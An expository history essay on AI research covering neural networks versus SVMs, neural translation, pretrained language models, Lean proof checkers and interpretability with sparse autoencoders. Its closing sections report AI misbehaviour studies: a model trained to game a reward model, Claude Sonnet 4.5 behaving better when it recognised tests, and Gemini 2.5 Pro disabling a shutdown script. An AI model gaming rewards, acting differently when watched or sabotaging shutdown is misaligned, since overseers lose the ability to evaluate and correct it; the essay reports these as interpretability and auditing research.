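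Neural networks had won image contests before they won ImageNet in 2012. Cireşan's group won one on German traffic signs in 2011, making fewer mistakes than the people who took the same test. But that contest covered only 43 kinds of sign, and computer vision researchers cared much more about ImageNet. They had agreed on its data and scoring before any network did well on it, so they couldn't easily dismiss the result. By 2014 nearly every entrant used a convolutional network.

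AlexNet had no layer-by-layer pretraining. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that they had left it out for simplicity and expected that it would help.

### What a skeptic could have tested in 1998

In 1998, an SVM was the right choice for learning from a few thousand labeled examples. It was at least as accurate as a neural network, needed less tuning, and gave the same result every time it was trained on the same data. Researchers who moved to SVMs because they wanted to understand why learning works also had a good reason, since SVMs came with theorems that networks mostly lacked.

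The theory of SVMs gave weaker grounds for thinking that networks had no future. Its error bound applied to SVMs and did not show how badly a large network would do. An SVM's training problem has a single best solution, but that solution need not give the lowest error on new data. Many researchers also expected a network with more weights than training examples to memorize its data and fail on anything new. Cireşan's best network had 12 million weights and was trained on 60,000 original digits, and it did very well on new ones, though constantly distorting the training digits helped.

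The digit results should have made skeptics more cautious too. Convolutional networks trailed SVMs on MNIST only briefly, around 2002, and they improved when trained on more images or on distorted copies of existing ones. In 1998, the developers of LeNet-5, a later version of LeNet1, expected their networks' advantage to grow with the size of the training data. In 2003, Simard and colleagues got better results than similar experiments had produced eight years earlier. They thought one likely reason was that computers had become about 30 times faster, which made hundreds of passes through the data practical.

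But nobody could have run the decisive experiments. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried ordinary networks on MNIST, and their graphics card made training another 40 times faster. On the older processors, the 115-hour run would have taken more than ten years. Judging by peak processor speeds, AlexNet would have needed roughly a century on the workstation that trained LeNet-5. There was also no collection of a million labeled photographs to train it on, and no cheap way to make one before photographs and paid workers were available online in large numbers. Hooker and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have both drawn general lessons from cases like this.

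Some missing pieces, such as rectifiers, were easier to supply. Researchers could have tried them in 1998, and Fukushima had used similar units decades earlier. But on small datasets the gain might have been too slight to notice, because SVMs would still have done about as well.

A funder in 1998 therefore had good reason to put most of its money into SVMs and related methods, but not to stop funding neural networks altogether. It would have been useful to measure how fast the networks' error fell as data and computing grew, and a small group could have done this with handwritten digits, without waiting for ImageNet. CIFAR's program kept a few such groups in contact with each other. The graphics cards were developed for computer games and the photographs came from the internet, so research funders didn't have to pay to produce either.

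## Language processing moves to neural networks, 2013 to 2026

When a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, the best translation programs were still statistical, phrase-based systems. These improved on IBM's Candide by translating short runs of words instead of single words. Neural networks overtook them within four years. By 2023, a single network trained on an enormous amount of text could do most of the tasks that language researchers had built separate programs for.

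### Translation scores, 2014 to 2016

Researchers compared translation systems using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human translation. Neural networks first raised these scores when researchers added them to phrase-based systems. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) notes that many groups used a network to re-rank candidate translations from a phrase-based system.

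Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built a translator from networks alone, with the encoder-decoder design that Kirov and Cotterell later used for past tenses. The first network turned an English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and the second wrote the French from them. Five such pairs together scored 34.8. An ordinary phrase-based system scored 33.3 and the best one 37.0, so anyone who wanted good translations in 2014 still had reason to choose the older method. When the networks re-ranked the ordinary system's candidate translations, its score rose to 36.5.

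A single pair's score rose from about 26 to 30.6 when the researchers fed it each English sentence backward. Reversing the sentences put the first English words close to the first French words, which made the connection between them easier to learn.

Squeezing every sentence into the same number of values was awkward, and a technique called attention removed the need. The first network keeps a separate list of numbers for each source word. Before writing each new word, the second network gives every source word a score *s* and converts the scores into weights:

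*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)).

It then multiplies each list by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose it is translating *the black cat* into French and is about to write *chat*. If the scores are 0, 0 and 3, *cat* gets a weight of 0.91 and the other two words get 0.045 each.

The University of Edinburgh worked on both kinds of system. Sennrich (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation*, gives its BLEU scores for English to German on one fixed test:

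| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | – |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

Two techniques account for much of the jump in 2016. Earlier networks could not produce words outside a fixed vocabulary, so Edinburgh's group split rare words into common pieces, such as *temper* and *ature*. The group also used back-translation, in which a second network translates ordinary German text into English to create extra training pairs. In one comparison, a neural system trained only on human translations scored 23.6, while a statistical system scored 24.4. Adding back-translation raised the neural system's score to 26.5.

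WMT, an annual translation contest, also asked people to rank the translations. In 2015 a neural system from Montreal tied for first place from English to German but came tenth of fourteen from Finnish to English. A year later, Edinburgh's neural system won outright in four of the eight translation directions it entered and tied for first in two more (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*).

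A rule-based system from the company PROMT won in English-to-Russian translation. BLEU, an automatic metric, understated the quality of such systems. In English-to-German translation, PROMT's system scored 23.4 and Edinburgh's phrase-based system scored 28.4, but the judges preferred PROMT's translations. Researchers who followed only the automatic scores would have thought hand-written rules were further behind than they were.

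When judges rated fluency and meaning separately, Edinburgh's neural network won mainly on fluency. Averaged over translations from four languages into English, it was 13% more fluent than a leading online statistical system but only 1% better at preserving meaning. It translated a German sentence about a man attacked by a thug as an attack "by the racket", because *Schläger* can mean either "thug" or "racket". In 1993, Candide had similarly beaten Systran on fluency but lost on meaning.

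### Google switches

Google began replacing its phrase-based translator in the autumn of 2016. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 to 6. The ratings for three of the six directions were:

| | Phrase-based | Neural | Human translator | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
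| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Google's claim that it cut translation errors by about 60% comes from the last column. The percentage measures how much of the gap between the old system's ratings and the human translators' ratings the new system closed, not a reduction in counted errors. The test also used isolated, fairly simple sentences, 500 for each pair of languages. Still, the improvement was large in every translation direction, and Google had good reason to switch for languages with plenty of translated text. Where such text was scarce, neural systems still often did worse than phrase-based ones.

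Wu and colleagues also found that, among neural systems, a higher BLEU score did not always mean better translations. Extra training aimed directly at BLEU raised the score from 40.4 to 41.2, but people rated the translations no better, so Google left that training out of the tests on its own data.

### One model replaces the pipeline

Most other language software in 2013 was a pipeline. In a system for finding complaints about a company in news stories, for example, one program labeled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and a parser worked out the grammar. Further programs picked out names, linked pronouns to them, and judged whether the sentence was negative. Each stage needed its own labeled data and passed its mistakes to the next. If five stages are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time.

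Pretrained models made most of these stages unnecessary. Google's BERT, released in 2018, learned by filling in words that its developers had hidden in ordinary text. To complete "She put the ___ in the oven", a model has to infer that the missing word is a noun and probably food. The original text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label it. Developers could then train BERT a little further on a few thousand labeled complaints and skip the tagger and the parser. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning of Stanford showed that BERT still represented grammar, by using a linear formula to recover much of a sentence's parse from the model's internal activity.

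OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, often didn't need the further training either. Users could describe a task in a few lines of English, with some examples, and the model would attempt it.

For most people, a parse was only a step toward something else. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports one researcher's joke that nobody ever visited "parser.yahoo.com". Parsers are still useful to linguists who want to study grammar itself.

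### What moved individual researchers

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Many described a cycle in which a striking result appears and people rush to apply the method to every task they can find, because such papers are quick and likely to succeed. Once the easy gains run out, others study the method's flaws or look for something new. BERT produced the biggest rush on record, and 46.7% of the papers published in the field's main archive in 2021 cited it.

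These rushes began with research results but continued because of convenience. One interviewee recalled spending about 90% of the time rewriting other people's programs from their papers. With shared software libraries, students could match the best published results within an hour of starting on a problem. Methods that the libraries didn't support still had to be built from scratch, so they took more work relative to the alternatives than before.

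Reviewing had a similar effect. One interviewee said that anyone who broke with the current approach would get bad reviews, which were "fatal". More interviewees complained that the reviewers were inexperienced. Some blamed DARPA's insistence on yearly scores, from about 2001, for holding back neural networks until 2011. Others thought the scores had rescued the field from elegant methods that didn't work. A yearly test is a fair way to choose between finished systems, but it penalizes ideas that won't work until computers have improved for another ten years.

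The interviewees had all published at least three papers and most had stayed in the field, so the interviews are weak evidence about why people left. One interviewee did remember linguists leaving because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning.

An oral history by Quanta Magazine (2025) adds the recollections of 19 researchers, several of whom had misjudged the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It relies on attention instead of reading words in order. R. Thomas McCoy's research team dismissed it as "a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas thought, and still thinks, that it is the wrong model of how to process language, but he had not realized what it could do with enough data.

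Christopher Potts of Stanford gave GPT-3 logic questions to prove to his group that it was a "party trick", but after repeated attempts he had to admit that it was much more. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried his former students' dissertation topics on it and estimated that he could reproduce five years of one student's work in a month. Both men knew the tasks well, and Potts was hoping the model would fail, so their changes of mind are better evidence than the number of papers citing BERT.

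ChatGPT, released on November 30, 2022, changed researchers' jobs as well as their opinions. At a leading conference a week later, researchers asked each other whether that conference would be the last. Nazneen Rajani worked at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and software. She recalls her manager telling her that the company had dismissed part of its research team and that everyone else would work on building models like ChatGPT. Researchers who changed subjects for that reason were responding to the job market, which gave them no evidence about whether other approaches could work.

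Some researchers remained unconvinced. Emily Bender of the University of Washington calls the shift to chatbots "a dead end". In late 2023 Yejin Choi showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, did very badly with three- or four-digit numbers. She was right about those models, but such weaknesses were poor predictors of what their successors could do.

### Does more computation always win?

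In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) offers a general explanation for changes like these. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a rival method outperforms it by using far more computation for search or learning. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing. He argues that researchers tend to treat the price as fixed because a single project is too short for them to notice the change.

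Translation fits this account fairly well. Phrase-based systems also learned from data, but their developers put much of their effort into designing extra measurements by hand. Edinburgh's system gained only 1.2 points in three years. Google's network trained for six days on 96 graphics processors and passed the best phrase-based score. Sam Bowman, who used to check the entries on a public leaderboard for language tasks, told Quanta Magazine that more and more of the winners were old or simple ideas made larger.

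But computation doesn't explain all of the gains. Reversing the English sentences added almost five points without a bigger network or more data. Back-translation fits Sutton's argument better because it let the network learn from more text, but people still had to invent the method. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related objection in *A Better Lesson* (2019), a week after Sutton's essay. He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in a picture, and that making a network learn this for itself would waste enormous amounts of computation. Sutton had accepted convolution as one of the few things worth building in, which leaves his rule rather vague about how much human knowledge is too much.

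His history is also oversimplified. He says that statistical methods won DARPA's speech competition in the 1970s, but Harpy, which met the targets, relied on a hand-written grammar as well as search.

The lesson is hardest to apply in advance. A bigger perceptron would not have helped Rosenblatt, because nobody could train its middle layers, and people can use "wait for cheaper computers" to excuse any method that isn't working yet. A funder can instead ask for evidence that a method improves with more data and computing. By that standard, neural translation deserved support in 2015, when it was still behind on Edinburgh's test.

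### Or do the available chips choose the winner?

Hooker proposes a different explanation, the hardware lottery, in which an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Sutton treats computing as a single quantity that keeps getting cheaper, but Hooker argues that it gets cheaper only for some ideas.

Google's translator shows how chips can shape a network's design. Reading a sentence in both directions helps a network, but Wu and colleagues did this in only one of the eight reading layers. If every layer had done it, the layers could not have run at the same time, and the team could have used only two graphics processors effectively. The transformer later removed this obstacle by processing all the words of a training sentence at once, which suits graphics processors. Hooker's explanation therefore fits the transformer's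 success over older networks well.

It works less well for explaining why neural translation beat phrase-based translation. Google's neural network suited graphics processors so badly that it translated 2.3 times faster on ordinary processors, yet people still preferred its translations to those of the phrase-based system. Google then ran it on its own chips (TPUs), which were 3.4 times faster than the ordinary processors. Here the company was building hardware to fit the idea. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues more generally that researchers should develop methods for chips that don't exist yet, to give manufacturers a reason to make them.

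The hardware lottery is also difficult to test, because nobody knows how a losing idea would have done on chips designed for it. According to *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), chips specialized for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and repeatedly refines it. That may be right, but supporters of any failed method can blame the hardware. The claim is more convincing if the method does well in small experiments where speed doesn't matter.

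### Language models and the Lean proof checker

Researchers have meanwhile found a new use for rules in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people can write proofs, and a small program at its core checks every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one starts with *a* = *m* + *m* and *b* = *n* + *n*. The proof has to supply a number that gives *a* + *b* when doubled. If a language model supplies *m* + *n*, Lean confirms that doubling it gives *a* + *b*. If the model supplies *m* × *n*, Lean rejects the proof, even if the accompanying explanation is persuasive.

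Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained a network to propose proof steps, which the proof checker Lean then checked. Successful proofs became new training examples. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, though it needed up to three days and people had to translate the problems into Lean's formal language. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. By then Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest with proofs that Lean accepted.

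In January 2026 two AI systems, Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, settled one of the many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced a Lean proof. The question was about when one product of factorials divides another. Later that year, AI systems proved far better-known conjectures, some also with Lean proofs.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. In November 2025 Aristotle proved another Erdős problem, but the formal statement it was given was easier than the problem Erdős and his colleagues had published. Somebody still has to read the statement, which is far less work than checking the whole proof.

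Whether this is a revival of symbolic AI depends on which part of the program has returned. Funding has, with investors putting more than $200 million into Harmonic by the end of 2025. But symbolic AI's core idea was that explicit rules could produce intelligent behavior, and in these systems a neural network finds the proof while the rules only check it. The network may not need the rules, since models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five problems at the 2025 Olympiad, writing in ordinary English for human graders. Lean mainly contributes certainty and an unlimited supply of automatically marked practice, which turns computation into learning, as Sutton recommends.

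Mathlib, Lean's shared library, is the better case for a revival. Volunteers have written out more than 200,000 theorems for it. The project resembles Cyc's plan to write down common sense, but mathematics suits this approach much better because Lean checks every new entry against the old ones, and theorems don't go out of date as facts about a company's products do.

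## Interpretability adopts sparse autoencoders and then retreats from them, 2017 to 2025

MYCIN could show a doctor the rule behind each of its questions, but a large language model has no such rules, only billions of weights that are meaningless individually. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behavior by the computations inside it. Funders of AI alignment support this work partly because a model's internal activity might reveal a dangerous flaw that its answers do not.

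Researchers began by studying single neurons. In 2023 many moved to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they used to search a model's internal activity for meaningful patterns. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on SAEs after a much simpler method outperformed SAEs on a practical test.

### Curves, cats and cars

In 2017 Chris Olah and two colleagues at Google published a method called feature visualization, which shows what a neuron in an image network responds to. It uses the same derivatives as backpropagation but changes the pixels instead of the weights. A program starts with random noise and keeps adjusting the picture so that a chosen neuron fires more strongly. For a neuron that detects curves, the result is a picture full of curves.

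By 2020 Olah was at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a research program in *Zoom In* after spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can read as small algorithms. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though they called their evidence for this "anecdotal".

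Their best evidence came from neurons called curve detectors. Photographs that made one of these neurons fire contained curves at a particular angle. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle started. The weights leading into the neuron also traced a curve, with positive weights from simpler detectors at matching angles and negative weights from those at opposing angles. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their explanation of how it worked, and it behaved much like the original. This would have been unlikely if their explanation were wrong.

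Other neurons had no single meaning. One, labeled 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no feature that cats and cars share. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they make circuits much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

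A circuit for cars suggested why such neurons exist. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detected cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer had no dedicated car detector, and the neuron's signal went to several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The network had therefore mixed cars with dogs after it had already separated them. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. Superposition was the leading explanation for several years, but Cammarata interpreted this evidence differently in 2026.

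### Three features in two neurons

The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a list with one number for each neuron. For example, a network with two neurons could store three features using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows from one point.

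When several features are on, the network adds their directions together. To recover a feature's value, it multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds up the results. A rectifier then sets negative sums to zero.

| Features that are on | Values of the two neurons | Sums for the three features | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
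| Second | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is on alone is recovered perfectly. When two are on, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are on, they cancel out completely. The arrangement is therefore only useful for features that are rarely on. If each is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when the first feature is on, there is only about a 2% chance that at least one other is on too. If each is on half the time, that chance is 75%.

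Both neurons are polysemantic here. The first, for example, has a positive value for one feature and a negative value for the other two. The fraction of a dimension each feature gets is the squared length of its direction divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. For each of these three features, that is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. They gave a network five features to store in two neurons. When all the features were usually on, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were rare enough, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the rectifier never stored more features than they had neurons, because the overlap always added more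 error than storing the extra features removed. This was good evidence that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far the results applied to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, one remedy is to train networks without it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this at the AI company Anthropic, where Olah now worked, and found that neurons could still have several meanings. They explained the result with a small example in which a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, exactly one of four features is present at a time, and each feature calls for a different next word.

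If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network gives the correct word a probability of 1 in that case and splits its probability evenly among three words in the others. Its average error, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the error is ln 2, or 0.69. Training reduces the error, so it favors the neuron that fires for two features. The example also weakens the case for superposition a little, because a neuron like 4e:55 could fire for several features for another reason.

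Bricken and colleagues therefore left the network as it was and trained a second one to take its activity apart. An SAE rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a large set. Let *x* be the list of values at one point in the model. The encoder calculates the strength of each feature *i*,

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ),

and the decoder tries to rebuild the list from those strengths,

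*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d*ᵢ is the direction of a feature, with length 1. Training adjusts the weights *w*, the directions *d*, and the constants *b* and *c* to reduce the loss,

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is *λ* times the total strength of the active features. Without the penalty, an SAE with enough features could copy its input, and researchers would learn nothing about that input. No one specifies in advance which features the SAE should find. After training, people or another language model read the text that activates each feature and try to name the feature.

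The loss isn't always lowest when an SAE finds the right features. In the triangle above, suppose the first two features nearly always occur together at full strength. An SAE that represents them separately has a penalty of 2*λ* each time. An SAE with one feature for the pair, in the direction (0.5, 0.87), rebuilds the same activity exactly with a penalty of only *λ*.

### From Arabic script to the Golden Gate Bridge

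In their main experiment, Bricken and colleagues used an SAE trained on 8 billion samples to decompose the activity of 512 neurons in a very small language model into 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the model's training text, but 81% of the text that activated the feature and 98% of the text that activated it strongly. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The researchers also searched for neurons that did the same job. Only one neuron had any Arabic script in the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of those 20 contained it. When the researchers trained a second model from different random starting weights, its SAE contained a very similar feature.

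They had picked features that were easy to check, so this example shows how good a feature can be but may not be typical. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) had independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which made it less likely that the results depended on one team's choices.

It was still unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activity from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in that layer's activity.

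According to Anthropic, one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they set that feature's activation far above its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery and security holes in computer code. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, because a model can represent lies without telling them.

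Larger SAEs also wasted a greater share of their features. About 2% of the features in the smallest SAE never activated in a sample of ten million words and word pieces, compared with 65% in the largest. Going from 4 to 34 million features increased the number in use only from about 2.7 million to about 12 million.

Neither paper had a good way to measure success. Bricken and colleagues searched for a single score to guide their work but had "yet to find anything satisfactory". Templeton and colleagues used the training loss because SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had little confidence that it was the best choice. For the next year, many researchers competed to build SAEs with a lower reconstruction error for the same number of active features.

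### SAEs against linear probes

Google DeepMind's team was among them. By early 2025 its members, including Smith and Rajamanoharan, wanted to know whether the work had produced anything useful. They looked for a task that other people cared about and on which they expected SAEs to do well, and chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property. Like a perceptron's output unit, it takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which are the values in that activity. An SAE probe instead takes a weighted sum of a few SAE features. Because a linear probe can use thousands of values, Smith and colleagues expected it to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. They thought an SAE probe would rely on the important concepts and so do better on unfamiliar requests.

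They trained the probes on 4,046 examples from Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. Some of the harmful requests came with one of four jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into answering. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The final test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a request in capital letters.

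The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe did well on new examples of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also got worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the model's real activity, which showed that the SAE was discarding information needed for the task.

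The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues had used SAE features to discover that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in a bracket, and had removed those differences. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on them. The team thought they could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

The result also has more than one explanation. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, the SAE correctly found none, and the probe succeeded by combining many other concepts. Alternatively, the model may have the concept and the SAE missed it. Which explanation is correct matters for understanding the model, but much less for detecting harmful intent.

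Smith and colleagues said that a result for one property in one model was not enough for the team to change direction. A broader test by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, in a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), had similar results. They compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 datasets, concentrating on conditions in which SAEs might have had an advantage: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also detect flaws in a dataset about as well. Two of the researchers had worked on DeepMind's test, so the studies were not fully independent, but other groups had also reported disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them.

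In March 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks on which they beat simple methods. They did not call SAEs useless, and they admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one. They would reconsider if someone made significant progress on the main flaws. The decision was well supported, because the team had chosen a task that it expected to favor SAEs and had improved the SAEs before accepting the result.

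### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Probes test whether SAEs are useful, but testing whether SAEs find the right features requires data whose features are already known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made such data by inventing 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions and adding together about 20 of them at a time. They gave four leading types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, which nobody knows for a real model. They then counted how many of the true features each type recovered.

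| | TopK | The other three types |
|---|---|---|
| True features recovered, all equally common | 99.9% | almost none |
| True features recovered, some common and some rare | 43% | 7–9% |
| Variation explained, some common and some rare | 71% | 71% |

The last row is the most important because all four types rebuilt the data equally well, although one had found about five times as many true features as the others. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common, because a rare feature contributes little to the average error.

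The invented data was harder than real data in one respect, because random directions overlap about five times as much in its 100 dimensions as in the 2,304 of Gemma 2's smallest version, which the researchers also studied. The low recovery rates may therefore not apply to language models. But TopK's near-perfect score when all the features were equally common shows that the task was possible, and the other types failed it despite a reconstruction score that most researchers would have called reasonable.

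Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on real models, where the true features are unknown. They compared normal SAEs with ones that could not learn properly because part of each was fixed at, or kept close to, its random starting values. The restricted SAEs did nearly as well as the normal ones on the field's usual tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily their features could be interpreted, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making precise changes to a model's output.

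The mildest of these restrictions still let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point. That is enough to give a direction an overlap of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma typically overlap by about 0.02. SAEs trained under this restriction could therefore still learn a good deal, so the experiment is better evidence that the usual tests are too easy than that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. It appeared in February 2026, too late to have influenced DeepMind's decisions, but it supports the team's distrust of reconstruction scores.

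### When nobody knows what to look for

SAEs have done best where nobody could have supplied the labeled examples that a linear probe needs. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic secretly trained a model to give answers that an automated scoring system would rate highly, even where that system was known to be wrong, and then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's internal activity, SAE features and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, praises the experiment but points out that the training data included obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a clever text search. The experiment shows that SAEs can help with an investigation, but not how much they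 add to a good text search.

Another discovery is easier to credit to SAEs. Researchers studying why models make things up found features that were active when the model could recall facts about a person or place in its input, and others that were active when it couldn't. Forcing these features on or off could make the model invent an answer instead of declining to give one, or refuse a question it would normally answer. The researchers hadn't used refusals to find these features, so the effect on refusals was an independent test of what the features meant.

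Google DeepMind concluded from such cases that SAEs are good for discovering unexpected things. Researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better by collecting examples of it.

### DeepMind gives up on reconstruction scores

The December statement went further than the decision on SAEs. The team had been pursuing ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a network almost completely. It now adopted pragmatic interpretability, which aims for partial understanding that solves a stated safety problem. The team gave several reasons for the change. Progress on reverse-engineering had been disappointing, at DeepMind and elsewhere. Recent models behaved in ways worth investigating directly, such as acting differently during tests. Most existing methods also struggled with models that reason at length before they answer.

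The statement is most useful to other researchers for its account of the team's mistakes. Google DeepMind said the team had made a significant tactical error by spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody expected one, and nobody could say what a smaller error meant for the questions the team cared about. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had learned little about whether SAEs could make any part of a model's activity readable, which was why it had adopted them. It learned far more from tests like the one on harmful requests. ARPA's speech program had a similar problem in 1976, when Harpy met its targets but nobody could say how much that mattered.

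The team's remedy was to ground each project in a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal that cannot yet be tested. Its main example came from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activity on two contrasting prompts to estimate the direction that represented being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. Misbehavior rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple method, though Google DeepMind would have predicted in 2024 that they would make such a job easier. Google DeepMind thought it unlikely that the subtraction had caused the misbehavior instead of revealing it, but agreed that researchers have to check for this.

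The team also recommended starting with the methods that take the least effort. It had earlier investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they never needed to examine its internal activity.

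In a companion piece, the Google DeepMind team listed what it would work on instead. The list included probes that monitor models for misuse using little compute, and methods for deciding whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused. It still included SAEs, as one way to suggest explanations that researchers would then test by other means.

### Gao's case for full understanding

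Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He gave two reasons to keep trying to understand networks completely. First, a scheming model and a confused one may behave identically, so tests of behavior might never separate them. Second, future AI systems will probably differ a lot from today's. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working than people who know only that it passes its tests.

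Gao agreed that research needs regular feedback, but thought that ambitious work already had it. For example, researchers can replace part of a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests. Gao took the zero scores as a sign of how much room there was for progress. They would also be expected if the goal were out of reach, and they can't show which method is better.

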